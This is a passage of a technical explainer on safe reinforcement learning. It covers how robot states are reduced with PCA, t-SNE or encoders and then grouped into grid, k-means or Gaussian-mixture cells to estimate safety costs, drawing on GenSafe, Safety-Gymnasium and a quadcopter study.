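# Grouping continuous states into discrete cells to learn safety costs

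## Safety costs and the reason for grouping states

Reinforcement learning uses trial and error to train an agent, a program that controls a robot, a vehicle or a simulated body. The agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for what happens, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the safety cost, which records harm or danger, and requires the agent to keep it low while pursuing reward. To do this, the agent must predict which actions will incur a cost, and it usually has to learn this from experience. One family of methods makes the learning easier by sorting situations into a limited number of groups, or cells, and learning one cost per cell instead of one per situation. How well this works depends on whether the situations in a cell have the same cost.

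### The constrained decision problem

A small robot on a flat floor serves as an example. The floor has a goal with several circular hazards around it, which the robot must not touch. At each discrete time step, the robot's state, s, is a vector of numbers giving its speed, its acceleration, and how near the goal and the hazards are in each direction. (Strictly, this vector is an observation, since sensors can miss things, but the literature commonly calls it the state.) The robot's action, a, consists of two numbers, one for driving forwards or backwards and one for turning. Its policy, π, is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

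Every step yields a reward R(s, a), positive when the robot gets closer to the goal, and a safety cost C(s, a), which is zero or more. A single step's cost says little about a policy, because an action can be harmless now and still put the robot on course for a hazard. What matters is the cost return, the sum of all the costs that follow, with later costs counting for less:

J_C(π) = E[ C(s_0, a_0) + γ C(s_1, a_1) + γ² C(s_2, a_2) + … ]

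The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and E denotes the average over everything random, including the starting state and the policy's choices. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the robot will reach a hazard in ten steps and spend three steps inside it, at a cost of 1 per step. Those three steps contribute 0.99^10 + 0.99^11 + 0.99^12, or about 2.69. If the hazard is a hundred steps away, the same three steps contribute about 1.09.

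A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) puts these pieces together. It consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, the reward, the cost, the discount factor and a distribution over starting states. The agent looks for the policy with the highest reward return J_R(π) among those that satisfy

J_C(π) ≤ d

where d is a threshold that a person chooses. A problem with several kinds of harm can have several cost functions, each with its own threshold.

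The constraint limits only the average cost, so a policy that incurs no cost in nine runs out of ten and a cost of 10d in the tenth satisfies it exactly. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call the CMDP the de facto standard in the field but also list stricter versions, such as a limit on the probability of a high total cost and a separate limit for each state.

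They give two reasons for keeping cost separate from reward. First, a designer who subtracts a penalty for each hazard has to choose its size, and can't calculate before training which size will give the desired level of safety. A penalty that is too small produces unsafe behaviour, while one that is too large may stop the agent from learning anything. Second, a fixed penalty doesn't limit harm during training, even if the final policy is safe. Someone still has to choose the limit d, but d is in units of harm, so it is much easier to argue about than an exchange rate between harm and progress.

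### Costs in Safety-Gymnasium

Much of the evidence on these methods comes from simulated robots. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extends an earlier benchmark by Ray and colleagues into a larger public collection of tasks, each with a reward and a separate cost. In its Level 1 Goal task, which is close to the example above, the robot must reach a goal while steering around hazards.

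The hazards are flat discs that the robot can drive over. According to Safety-Gymnasium's description of its objects, the cost of a hazard starts at its edge and grows in proportion to the hazard's radius minus the robot's distance from the centre. However, a default setting, documented on Safety-Gymnasium's *BaseTask* page, reduces the cost of any step to either 1 or 0. A robot just inside the rim of a hazard incurs the same cost of 1 as a robot in the middle. Because the cost stays at 0 until the robot enters the hazard, it gives no indication that the robot is getting close.

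Binary costs do make the totals easy to read. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and Ji and colleagues set the limit at 25, which allows the robot to spend 2.5 per cent of its time in violation. They first trained a robot with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that ignores cost altogether. It averaged a cost of 48.20 per episode on the Goal task and 151.38 on the harder Button task, both at Level 1. (These must be plain sums over an episode. With γ at 0.99, a cost of 1 at every step for ever would come to only 100.)

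Ji and colleagues also ran eight algorithms that take the constraint into account. Four finished within the cost limit on the Goal task, but only one did on the Button task, with a cost of 20.88. Its reward was −0.12, compared with 26.10 for PPO, so it seems to have stayed safe largely by not doing the task. Keeping within a cost limit is hard on these tasks even at the end of training, when all the data has been collected.

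### Why the agent has to learn the cost

In a simulator, someone has already written the cost function, but outside one this is often impossible. Low and Kumar (2025) point out in *TraCeS* that specifying a cost function means anticipating every possible unsafe behaviour, so they instead learn what counts as safe from a small number of labelled examples. Ray and colleagues address a related objection from critics of constrained reinforcement learning, who argue that a badly designed cost can produce an unsafe agent just as a badly designed reward can, so the constraint only moves the problem. They reply that methods for learning rewards from human data can also learn costs. They also conjecture that a learned cost will transfer between tasks better than a learned reward, because a rule against striking people applies whatever the robot is building.

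Even when a formula for the cost exists, the agent typically has no access to it and has to work out the pattern from the costs it observes after its actions. The cost return is even harder to know, because it depends on how the environment responds to actions and on what the policy will do next, and the policy changes with every update.

The usual remedy is to train a neural network on the agent's own experience to predict the cost return from any state. Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *GenSafe*, identify the start of training as the weak point of this approach, because the network has few samples to learn from and its estimates are poor. The agent also relies on those estimates most heavily at this stage, since its policy is most dangerous before it has learned what to avoid. In their example, an untrained driving agent may hit obstacles repeatedly before training produces a usable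 controller.

More data would fix the estimates, but collecting it is dangerous. A method that learns only from experience has to enter unsafe regions before it can recognise them, as Zhou and colleagues concede of their own method. A robot that had to learn about every position and heading separately would have to drive into the hazard from every side. It would need far fewer collisions if it could apply what it learned from one to all similar approaches. Inferring more from each sample therefore makes learning safer, which is the main reason for treating many states as one.

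### Why a grid over the raw state fails

The obvious way to group states is with a grid, which divides the range of each number in the state into intervals and makes each combination of intervals a cell. Each cell stores the average cost recorded in it. With a state of two numbers and ten intervals for each, the grid has 10 × 10 = 100 cells. In general, m intervals in each of n dimensions give m^n cells.

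States in Safety-Gymnasium have many more than two dimensions. In the Button task, the robot must touch the current target among four buttons. At Level 1, according to Safety-Gymnasium's *Button* page, it incurs a cost for pressing a wrong button, touching any of four moving objects called gremlins, or entering any of four hazards. It perceives all of these through a simulated lidar that divides the circle around it into 16 sectors. A sector's reading is 0 if the sector is empty and rises towards 1 as the nearest object gets closer, so an object at 90 per cent of the sensor's range gives 0.1. The lidar takes separate sets of 16 readings for the buttons, the target, the gremlins and the hazards, 64 in all. The simplest robot, called Point, adds 12 readings of its own motion and orientation, for a total of 76 dimensions.

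Dividing each of 76 dimensions into ten intervals gives 10^76 cells. Zhou and colleagues, who use this task as their worked example, had 20,000 samples after the first round of training. If they were spread evenly, those samples would fill grids of different sizes as follows.

| Dimensions | Cells at ten intervals each | Average samples per cell |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 200 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 20 |
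| 4 | 10,000 | 2 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.2 |
| 76 | 10^76 | 2 × 10^−72 |

The grid stops being useful at about four dimensions. Coarser intervals do not solve the problem for a state with 76 dimensions. Splitting each reading into only "low" and "high" still gives 2^76 cells, or roughly 7.6 × 10^22, so almost every new state would fall into a cell with no samples, and the agent would have no data for estimating its cost. With intervals that coarse, the agent also could not distinguish a hazard under the robot from one a short drive away.

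Most of the 10^76 cells describe situations that cannot occur. Four hazards cannot fill all sixteen hazard sectors with independent readings, and the target readings always agree with one of the buttons. The real variety of situations is much smaller than 10^76, but it is still large. The four buttons, four gremlins and four hazards each have two coordinates relative to the robot, which makes 24 numbers without including any motion. Dividing each number's range into ten intervals would give 10^24 cells. Treating identical objects as interchangeable lowers that by a factor of about 14,000, to roughly 7 × 10^19.

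Nearly all of a grid's cells cover states the robot never visits. A method that placed its cells where the data are could use far fewer.

### One cost per cell

Such a method needs a rule that assigns states to cells. This rule is the abstraction function, φ. It takes any state s and returns the number of a cell:

φ(s) ∈ {1, 2, …, k}

where k is the number of cells. The grid is one example of an abstraction function, with a hopelessly large k. Nothing in the definition requires cells to be boxes or to have equal sizes, or even requires the states in a cell to lie close together.

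Once φ is fixed, the agent keeps one number c for each cell and action, normally the average of the costs it has observed there, and uses that number for every state in the cell:

Ĉ(s, a) = c(φ(s), a)

The hat marks an estimate. The estimated function is piecewise constant, meaning that for a given action it has the same value throughout each cell. If the robot has visited a cell 200 times and then reaches a new state in that cell, it already has an estimate based on 200 observations of other states. The robot's action has only two dimensions, so an ordinary grid can handle the actions.

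A binary cost is also piecewise constant, equal to 1 in one region and 0 in another. If the cell borders followed the edges of the hazards, the estimate could be exactly right. Where a border misses the edge, a mixed cell contains both safe and unsafe states. Suppose that for some action, 60 of the 200 samples in a cell were unsafe. The estimate for the whole cell is then 0.3, although no state in it has that cost. This overestimates the danger of the safe states and, worse, underestimates the danger of the unsafe ones.

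The choice of φ is thus a compromise. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, sets three requirements for an abstraction: it can still represent near-optimal behaviour, the agent can construct it efficiently, and it shortens planning or learning. For safety costs, the first requirement means that φ must keep safe and unsafe states apart. A fine enough grid over the raw state would come close to meeting this requirement but would take impractically long to fill with data. A single cell containing every state would need hardly any data, but the agent could not use it to distinguish safe states from unsafe ones.

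The methods that follow look for a φ between these extremes. They first reduce the state to two or three numbers, aiming to keep similar states near each other, and then divide this reduced space into perhaps a hundred cells. They estimate each cell's cost from the samples in it. For example, in GenSafe, the method of Zhou and colleagues, the agent uses these estimates to check each action before taking it. If the estimated costs are too high, the agent looks for a similar action with acceptable costs. These methods rely on the smoothness assumption, that nearby states have similar safety costs, which can first fail when the state is reduced from 76 numbers to two.

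## Reducing a state to a few dimensions

Every method of dimensionality reduction loses some of the differences between states when it reduces 76 numbers to two. For safety costs, it matters whether the lost differences include those that separate safe states from unsafe ones.

### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions in which the data vary most. It subtracts the average state s̄ from every state and finds the direction w_1 along which the results are most spread out. It then finds w_2, the most spread-out direction at right angles to w_1, and so on. With two directions, a state's new coordinates are

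y = ( w_1 · (s − s̄), w_2 · (s − s̄) )

Each coordinate is a weighted sum of the original readings, so PCA is quick to compute and can place a new state immediately.

PCA can miss danger because it keeps only the directions in which the data vary most. If the robot spends most of its time far from hazards, its hazard readings barely change, and PCA gives them little weight. A linear projection can also make separate groups overlap. *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (Li and Mossel, 2026) illustrates this with ten clusters of 100 points whose centres are all equally far apart. The centres vary equally in nine directions, so two directions capture only two-ninths of the variation between clusters. The nonlinear method t-SNE separates the same clusters.

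### How t-SNE draws its map

GenSafe reduces states to two dimensions with t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding (t-SNE), which Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2008 to visualise data. The method gives each of the n states a point on a map and moves the points until close neighbours in the data are also close neighbours on the map. It has no formula that turns a state into coordinates.

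It begins by measuring how similar each state j is to state i:

p_{j|i} = exp(−‖s_i − s_j‖² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(−‖s_i − s_k‖² / 2σ_i²)

The numerator shrinks quickly with distance, and the denominator makes the similarities from state i to all the others add up to 1. The width σ_i controls how far the neighbourhood extends. If there are three other states, at distances 1, 2 and 3 from state i, their similarities are 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01 when σ_i = 1, and 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18 when σ_i = 2.

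The user does not set these widths directly but chooses a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours each state should have. Formally, it is the exponential of the entropy of the shares:

perplexity = exp( −Σ_j p_{j|i} ln p_{j|i} )

If a state divides its similarity equally among m others, its perplexity is m. In the example, the perplexity is 1.7 with the narrow width and 2.8 with the wide one. For each state, t-SNE searches for the σ_i that produces the chosen perplexity, so σ_i is small where the data are dense and large where they are sparse. *A Survey* (2025), an overview of dimensionality reduction methods, warns that too low a perplexity may break up clusters and too high a perplexity can hide local structure.

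State i may be one of j's closest neighbours without the reverse being true, so t-SNE combines the two similarities into p_ij = (p_{j|i} + p_{i|j}) / 2n. It then computes a matching set of similarities between the points y_i on the map:

q_ij = (1 + ‖y_i − y_j‖²)^−1 / Σ_{k≠l} (1 + ‖y_k − y_l‖²)^−1

This function falls off much more slowly with distance. Before normalisation, a distance of 3 gives a value of 0.011 in the data (with σ_i = 1) but 0.1 on the map, where two points would have to be 9.4 apart to reach 0.011. Moderately different states can therefore sit well apart on the map, which relieves the crowding caused by squeezing many dimensions into two.

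The best map is the one that minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of similarities:

KL = Σ_{i≠j} p_ij ln( p_ij / q_ij )

This is zero only when they agree exactly. Starting from a rough arrangement, t-SNE repeatedly shifts every point, pulling a pair together if p_ij is larger than q_ij and pushing it apart if p_ij is smaller. It usually strengthens the pull during the early steps, a phase called early exaggeration. It stops when no small shift improves the map, although a very different arrangement might be better. Two runs with different starting positions can therefore give different maps.

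t-SNE is slow because it compares every pair of states, and the 20,000 states from GenSafe's first round of training form about 200 million pairs. Faster approximations exist, and Zhou and colleagues also cap the number of states that GenSafe passes to t-SNE, using a random subset when there are more states than the cap allows.

### What the map does not preserve

The t-SNE objective penalizes separating similar states more than placing dissimilar states close together. If similar states end up far apart, a large p_ij meets a small q_ij, which adds a large term to the sum. If dissimilar states end up close together, their p_ij is tiny and so is their term. They raise the total only indirectly, because their large q_ij leaves less probability for other pairs. For learning safety costs, this second error is usually worse, because it can put safe and unsafe states in the same cell.

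Distances between clusters on the map are also unreliable. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, trace part of the problem to a property of the first formula. Adding the same constant C to every squared distance in the data multiplies the numerator and every term in the denominator by exp(−C/2σ_i²). This factor cancels, so the similarities and the map stay the same.

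When C is large enough, all the distances are nearly equal and the clusters almost vanish from the data, but they look just as distinct on the map. Bergam and colleagues prove that even a perfectly clustered map can come from data with arbitrarily weak clusters. So a wide gap between safe and unsafe points on a t-SNE map is not evidence of a wide safety margin.

Adding a constant does not change the order of each state's neighbours, which limits the problem this result poses for building cells. If cells only need to group nearest neighbours, the true distances between states may not matter. The exact construction can also require almost as many dimensions as there are points, far more than the robot's 76.

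The map also doesn't show density or cluster size, because the widths are adjustable. If an isolated cluster shrinks to a tenth of its size, the search makes the widths a tenth as large, and the similarities within the cluster stay the same. Two areas of equal size on the map can therefore cover very different ranges of states. An agent that assigns one cost to each area may average over nearly identical states in one area and very different states in the other.

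Unusual states are a more direct concern, because the map may not show how far they are from the rest. The similarities from each state add up to 1, so even a state far from all the others has to have neighbours. Its total share of the p_ij is at least 1/(2n), half the average, which pulls it towards the rest. Bergam and colleagues prove that, for large data sets, no finished map can separate one point from the others by a gap of more than about 3.27 times the others' diameter (or 3.27 units, if that diameter is below 1). In their experiments, the gap rarely exceeded 0.2 times the diameter.

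They also tried both methods on 5,050 financial records with 30 features each, including 50 fraudulent records. PCA kept most of the fraudulent records apart, while t-SNE mixed them in with the rest. t-SNE could similarly mix a robot's rare and dangerous states, such as spinning at a speed it had reached only once, in with ordinary ones. But many unsafe states are not unusual in this way. A robot just inside a hazard has almost the same readings as one just outside.

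Some losses are unavoidable with any two-dimensional map. Li and Mossel consider points scattered at random over a high-dimensional sphere, where every point is a fair distance from every other. If the map has far fewer boxes than points, nearly every point must share a box with another that was not close to it in the data. With 20,000 points and 200 boxes, at most 200 points, or 1 per cent, can have a box to themselves.

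Li and Mossel then prove that, for such data, minimizing t-SNE's objective puts almost all the points in nearly the same spot. Their proof assumes one fixed width for every point, but in normal use the perplexity determines the widths. With a perplexity of 30, their maps of 1,000 points got steadily worse as the dimension rose from 2 to 20, but did not collapse at 20. By five dimensions, many points sat next to points that were far from them in the data.

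In a variant of this experiment that is more relevant to cells, Li and Mossel removed a wide band around the middle of the 20-dimensional sphere, leaving two separate caps. The map showed two clean clusters but lost the local structure of the data inside each one. A map can therefore get the large groups right while being uninformative within them, which matters because a method with a hundred cells will usually have to divide those groups further. Robot states are not scattered evenly over a sphere, so the effect should be weaker for them, by an amount that depends on how many dimensions the states actually fill.

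### Placing new states

t-SNE produces coordinates only for the states it was given. The agent meets new states at every step and cannot redraw the map each time. In GenSafe, Zhou and colleagues therefore train a neural network on pairs of original states and map coordinates, so that it learns to predict a point on the map from any state. The abstraction function then has two stages: the network converts the state to two coordinates, and a classifier finds the cell that contains them.

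The network also introduces error because it does not reproduce the t-SNE coordinates exactly, even for the states it was trained on. GenSafe fits its cells to the t-SNE coordinates but assigns new states to cells using the network's output, so a small error near a border can put a state in the neighbouring cell.

A larger error can occur where t-SNE has separated neighbouring points. When Li and Mossel mapped 1,000 points from a circle, the result was an open curve, and points that had been neighbours on either side of the break were now far apart. A neural network normally computes a continuous function, so it cannot jump from one end of the curve to the other. Instead, it maps states around the break to places in between, which may be empty or belong to unrelated states. More training data would narrow the affected region but could not remove it.

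### Choosing what counts as similar

t-SNE's result depends on the distances it starts from. GenSafe uses Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between two states' readings. Zhou and colleagues first scale every reading to the same range, because otherwise the readings with the largest numerical values would dominate the distance.

After scaling, all 76 readings count equally, whether or not they relate to safety. If the robot crosses the rim of a hazard and the corresponding lidar reading rises by 0.05, the cost changes from 0 to 1, but the state moves a distance of only 0.05. If a button at 90 per cent of the sensor's range passes from one sector to the next, one reading falls from 0.1 to 0 and another rises from 0 to 0.1. This change is harmless, but the state moves a distance of 0.14, almost three times as far.

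Zhou and colleagues nevertheless report that t-SNE grouped safe states with safe ones and unsafe with unsafe, based on a plot of 20,000 states from the Button task, coloured by cost. t-SNE did not use the costs to draw the map, which makes the grouping more meaningful. But the 20,000 states come from only 20 episodes, and a state's nearest neighbours are often the steps just before and after it. A robot that enters a hazard usually stays there for several steps, so some grouping would appear even if the map did not place separate collisions near each other.

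An alternative is to compare what happens after each state. Zhehua Zhou, GenSafe's first author, had already tried this with different colleagues in *Learning a Low-dimensional Representation of a Safe Region for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Oguz and colleagues, 2020). Their agent has a corrective controller that takes over when the system seems about to become unsafe and tries to return it to a stable condition. They count a state as safe if the controller can recover from it, and two states as similar if the recoveries from them follow similar trajectories.

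To compare trajectories, they use dynamic time warping, which matches the points of two sequences in order but can match one point to several consecutive points in the other sequence. It chooses the matching with the smallest total distance. For the sequences 0, 0, 1, 2 and 0, 1, 2, 2, a step-by-step comparison gives a total difference of 2. Dynamic time warping gives 0, because the sequences pass through the same values and differ only in timing. Two recoveries that follow the same course at different speeds therefore count as alike.

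Even so, a safe and an unsafe state can have similar trajectories, for example if one recovery narrowly succeeds and the other narrowly fails. Zhou, Oguz and colleagues therefore add a small penalty when the outcomes differ. If ω_ij is the warped distance between trajectories i and j, and ω_max is the largest such distance in the training data, the final distance is

Ω_ij = ω_ij / ω_max + δ, if one state is safe and the other unsafe
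Ω_ij = ω_ij / ω_max, if both are safe or both unsafe

with δ = 0.01. This replaces the Euclidean distance in the formula for p_{j|i}, and the rest of t-SNE is unchanged.

A penalty of just 1 per cent of the maximum distance can have a large effect because t-SNE's widths, σ_i, adapt to local distances. If a state's neighbours lie about 0.005 away and σ_i is also 0.005, raising one distance from 0.005 to 0.015 reduces that neighbour's weight by a factor of about 55. With σ_i at 0.1, the same penalty would change the weight by only 1 per cent. The penalty thus acts mainly on states that would otherwise be almost indistinguishable. Zhou, Oguz and colleagues warn that a large δ could obscure the information in the trajectories.

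This distance is closer to what a safety method needs, but obtaining it requires a corrective controller and a simulator that can start from any chosen state and run the recovery to its end. GenSafe needs neither, since it works only with the data that the agent collects while learning. Zhou and colleagues give this as their main reason for using t-SNE in GenSafe.

### The quadcopter study

Zhou, Oguz and colleagues tested the trajectory-based distance on a simulated quadcopter, a drone with four rotors. Its state has 12 numbers, three each for position, orientation, velocity and rotation speed. They generated 10,000 starting states, all at the same position, at a height of 2 metres, with random values for the other nine numbers. The drone could start upside down, moving at up to 3 metres per second along each axis and rotating at up to 10 radians per second about each axis. From every state,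 they ran the corrective controller and recorded whether it brought the drone back to a hover without a crash.

With a perplexity of 40, t-SNE produced a two-dimensional map that clearly separated safe and unsafe states. The penalty δ had already pushed states with different outcomes apart, so this separation is weaker evidence than it appears. The network that places new states is a better test because it receives only the 12 numbers, not the outcome. Zhou, Oguz and colleagues used a network with two layers of 128 neurons and found that it moved some of the training states slightly. They plot these shifts but do not report their average size or how many states changed cell.

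They avoid a mismatch that remains in GenSafe. After training the network, they use it to recompute the coordinates of all 10,000 states and build the cells from the results, so training states and new states pass through the same function. They also argue that the remaining errors do no harm because later data correct the safety estimates. But those updates change the estimate for each cell, not the map. If the network puts safe and unsafe states in the same cell, more data will only make the estimate for that mixture more accurate.

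For comparison, Zhou, Oguz and colleagues used a reduced state chosen by hand from knowledge of the physics, made up of the drone's velocities in the x and y directions. An earlier study had used these two features for the simpler task of flying forwards. They tested both reductions on a second simulated drone, which stood in for the real one and had a mass of 0.8 kilograms instead of 1 and a maximum lift of 145 newtons instead of 200.

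In a small region, with each orientation angle within 60 degrees of level and rotation speeds of at most 3 radians per second, the velocity features separated safe from unsafe states reasonably well, and the learned map was only marginally better. This region covers a third of the range of each angle and 30 per cent of the range of each rotation speed, or about a thousandth of the full volume. Over the full range of states, the velocity features no longer gave a clear boundary, and many cells had an estimated probability of safety near 0.5, but the learned map still separated the two groups. The full range includes upside-down drones, which can have the same two velocities as level ones, so no division of those velocities into cells could separate them.

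The result shows that a reduction can work well near normal operation and fail once the agent explores more widely. It is less convincing as evidence for learned maps in general, because velocity alone is a weak baseline over the full range, and a designer who expected the drone to turn over would have included its tilt. The comparison also uses plots instead of error rates. Zhou, Oguz and colleagues drew the test states at random and did not run a learning agent, in order to isolate the quality of the map, so this experiment does not show how many crashes the map would prevent.

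The method is also limited because the map comes entirely from the simulator. If the simulator differs greatly from the real system, the two coordinates may leave out whatever determines safety in reality. Zhou, Oguz and colleagues expect more cells to end up with estimates near 0.5 in that case, which gives the agent little guidance. They suggest requiring a higher estimated probability of safety before letting the agent act freely, which makes the agent more cautious but does not improve the map.

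### Learned encoders

Both studies first draw a map and then train a network to imitate it. An encoder skips the first stage: it is a neural network that learns its own reduced coordinates and can apply them to any state. The most familiar way to train one is as part of an autoencoder, which adds a second network, the decoder, to reconstruct the original state from the coordinates. If e is the encoder and g the decoder, training minimises

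Σ_i ‖s_i − g(e(s_i))‖²

The encoder has no t-SNE coordinates to imitate, so the imitation error disappears. Because the encoder is continuous, it cannot split a connected region of states into separate pieces as t-SNE does, although it can map distant states to the same point. If the encoder and decoder are linear, the best encoder keeps the same directions as PCA. Nonlinear layers let it follow curved patterns in the data.

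A plain autoencoder shares the main weakness of PCA and Euclidean distance, since it has no information about safety. An error in reconstructing a distant button counts as much as an equal error in reconstructing a hazard. One remedy is to train a third network, h, to predict the cost from the reduced coordinates and the action, and to minimise both errors together:

Σ_i ‖s_i − g(e(s_i))‖² + λ Σ_i ( c_i − h(e(s_i), a_i) )²

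Here c_i is the observed cost and λ sets the importance of predicting it. A larger λ pushes the encoder to keep hazards and gremlins distinct, even if it loses harmless detail. The δ in the quadcopter study has a similar purpose, but it affects only the distances between training states, whereas here the costs shape the encoder itself, which also places new states. An encoder can also learn to group states that lead to similar costs and next states, which is the idea behind bisimulation.

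The cost term needs examples of harm, which are scarce at the start of training, when GenSafe is meant to help. If λ is very large, the encoder becomes little more than a cost predictor with a narrow middle layer. In one GenSafe experiment, Zhou and colleagues replaced the cell-based model with a simple neural network that estimated costs, and safety improved very little. An encoder that relies mostly on early cost data could have the same problem. One that relies mostly on reconstruction can learn from every state the agent visits, but it may leave out the hazards. Zhou and colleagues concede that t-SNE may lose substantial information and suggest that learned representations could replace it, including a type of autoencoder designed to separate the causes behind the data.

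## Dividing the reduced space into cells

After the reduction, every state is a point with two or three coordinates, but hardly any two points coincide. To pool their costs, a method has to group the points into cells, usually with a fixed grid, k-means clustering or a Gaussian mixture model.

### Grids, k-means and Gaussian mixtures

For a grid, the designer sets a range and a step size for each coordinate. In the quadcopter study, Zhou, Oguz and colleagues divided both coordinates from −30 to 30 into steps of 1, which gives 60 × 60 = 3,600 square cells. The point (12.4, −7.8) lies 42.4 steps from the left edge and 22.2 from the bottom, so it falls in column 43 and row 23. The borders are straight lines parallel to the axes, and the data don't affect them within the chosen range. On a t-SNE map even their direction is arbitrary, because rotating the map leaves the distances between points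 unchanged.

In k-means, the user chooses only the number of cells, k. The algorithm looks for the k centres μ_1, …, μ_k that minimise the total squared distance from each point to its nearest centre:

Σ_i min_j ‖y_i − μ_j‖²

K-means assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. A new point goes to the nearest centre. The border between two neighbouring cells is the straight line halfway between their centres, so every cell is a convex polygon. The result depends on where the centres start, so users commonly run the algorithm several times and keep the best result.

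A Gaussian mixture model treats the points as draws from k overlapping bell-shaped distributions, or components:

p(y) = Σ_j w_j N(y; μ_j, S_j)

Here w_j is the share of points that component j produces, μ_j is its centre, and the covariance matrix S_j sets its width in each direction and its tilt. The fitting procedure, expectation–maximisation, also alternates between two steps, computing the probability that each point came from each component and then re-estimating every component from all the points, weighted by those probabilities. A new point goes to the component with the largest value of w_j N(y; μ_j, S_j). The borders between cells are generally curves, such as ellipses and hyperbolas, because the components can differ in width and tilt.

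The two clustering methods can divide the same data very differently. Suppose that points on a line form two groups of equal size, one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the other with mean 10 and standard deviation 3. If k-means has its centres at 0 and 10, the border is at 5. The mixture puts it at 2.8, because beyond that a point is more likely to come from the wider group. It also has a second border at −5.3, below which the wider group is again more likely because the narrow group's density falls faster with distance from its mean. A new state at −6 would therefore receive the cost estimate of the group centred at 10. A mixture's cell can consist of separate pieces on opposite sides of another cell, which cannot happen with k-means or a grid.

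In GenSafe, Zhou and colleagues fit a mixture model to the t-SNE coordinates and keep only the number of the component that each state falls into. They rebuild the model at intervals as new data arrive. Cell numbers don't correspond between rebuilds, so the agent recomputes all the estimates from its stored samples. The quadcopter's map and grid stay fixed, so each cell can accumulate evidence.

### Unevenly spread data

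Zhou and colleagues chose a mixture because a fixed grid may work badly when the points are unevenly spread. Suppose 90 per cent of 20,000 points lie in just 10 cells of a 10 × 10 grid. Those cells hold 1,800 points each, while the other 90 hold about 22 each. The agent can distinguish only ten kinds of situation in the region where it spends 90 per cent of its time. Reducing the dense cells to 200 points each requires a finer grid of 900 cells, which leaves only about 2.5 points in each of the 810 cells outside the dense region.

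The main drawback is that both regions have to use the same step size. The wasted cells take up little memory. With many centres on a two-dimensional map, k-means places them at a density roughly proportional to the square root of the point density. In this example, about 50 of 100 centres would go to the dense region, leaving 360 points per cell there and 40 per cell elsewhere.

One safety advantage of a grid is that a state can be recognized as unfamiliar when it falls in an empty cell. Zhou, Oguz and colleagues treat the states in any cell with fewer than three samples as unsafe until more data arrive. Clustering assigns every new point to a cell, however far it is from the data, and gives it that cell's cost. A mixture could flag such points by their low density p(y), but not an unusual state that the reduction had already placed among ordinary ones.

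The densest region also does not necessarily need the smallest cells. Liu (2022) notes in *Hierarchical Clustering Based State Abstraction In Reinforcement Learning* that the states an agent visits tend to follow a long-tailed distribution, because the agent comes to prefer actions that lead to particular states. A robot that has learned to keep its distance from hazards mostly records states on open floor. Clustering then splits the safe states into many cells and groups the rare states near a hazard into a few large ones.

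### Choosing the number of cells

To set the number of cells in GenSafe, the user estimates how many samples a cell needs to be representative, then divides the total number of samples by that estimate. Zhou and colleagues leave the estimate to the user's judgement, so the number of cells depends on it. In the Button task, they used 100 cells for 20,000 samples, an average of 200 each.

The quadcopter study has 10,000 samples for 3,600 cells, an average of 2.8 per cell. If the samples were spread uniformly at random, about 47 per cent of the cells would have fewer than three and count as unsafe by default. The actual samples form clumps, so more cells are nearly empty, but fewer new states should fall into those cells. Later data fill the gaps slowly. After 100 updates of 20 samples each, the second simulated drone had contributed 2,000 results, fewer than one per cell.

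Such a fine grid can be reasonable, because large samples are mainly useful for measuring the mixture of safe and unsafe states in a cell. If every state in a cell had the same fixed cost, a single sample would reveal it. Smaller cells are also less likely to be mixed. A straight line between safe and unsafe states crosses at most 2m − 1 cells of an m × m grid, which is 19 per cent of the cells when m is 10 and 3.3 per cent when m is 60. However, three samples are too few to show reliably whether a cell is mixed. If 30 per cent of its states are unsafe, three independent samples will all be safe 34 per cent of the time.

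GenSafe would benefit from more samples per cell for two reasons. Its samples are consecutive steps from 20 episodes, so 200 of them may come from only a few separate encounters with a hazard. It also estimates which cell each action leads to, which divides a cell's samples among as many as 100 possible next cells. The quadcopter's samples are independent, and each has one recorded outcome.

### Cells for actions

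The average of 200 does not yet account for actions. GenSafe estimates a cost for each combination of state cell and action cell, and divides the actions with an ordinary grid. As with states, dividing each of n dimensions into k intervals gives k^n cells, so three intervals for each of the robot's two controls give 3² = 9 cells. An action belongs to the cell with the nearest centre, which in a uniform grid is the cell that contains it. Zhou and colleagues prefer a grid for actions because it is quick to compute and avoids the errors that a further reduction would introduce.

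Dividing actions into cells multiplies the number of costs to estimate. Zhou and colleagues suggest using about as many action cells as state cells, which would reduce the 200 samples per estimate to two.

| Cells | Samples | Costs to estimate | Average samples per estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenSafe, 100 state cells, no action cells | 20,000 | 100 | 200 |
| GenSafe, 100 state cells, 9 action cells | 20,000 | 900 | 22 |
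| GenSafe, 100 state cells, 100 action cells | 20,000 | 10,000 | 2 |
| Quadcopter, 3,600 state cells, no action cells | 10,000 | 3,600 | 2.8 |

The quadcopter study needs no action cells because the corrective controller chooses its own actions. In GenSafe, the shortage of samples eases as training continues, since each round adds another 20,000 until the data set reaches its size limit. But GenSafe is mainly meant to help in the first rounds, when the shortage is worst. The samples are also unevenly divided among the actions, because a policy takes some actions far more often than others.

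Using fewer action cells would make the averages more reliable but give the agent less guidance in choosing actions. With three intervals per control, full speed and a moderately fast approach may share a cell, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. For the hazards in these tasks, coarse action cells may do little harm to the estimate of immediate cost, because that cost depends on the robot's position and one action moves it only a short distance. They have a greater effect on predictions of where the robot will go next.

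The grid is practical only for a few action dimensions, and Zhou and colleagues assume two or three. A robot arm with ten joints would need 3^10 = 59,049 action cells even with three intervals per joint. For such cases they suggest grouping actions the same way as states, using t-SNE followed by a mixture model.

### Borders that ignore the cost

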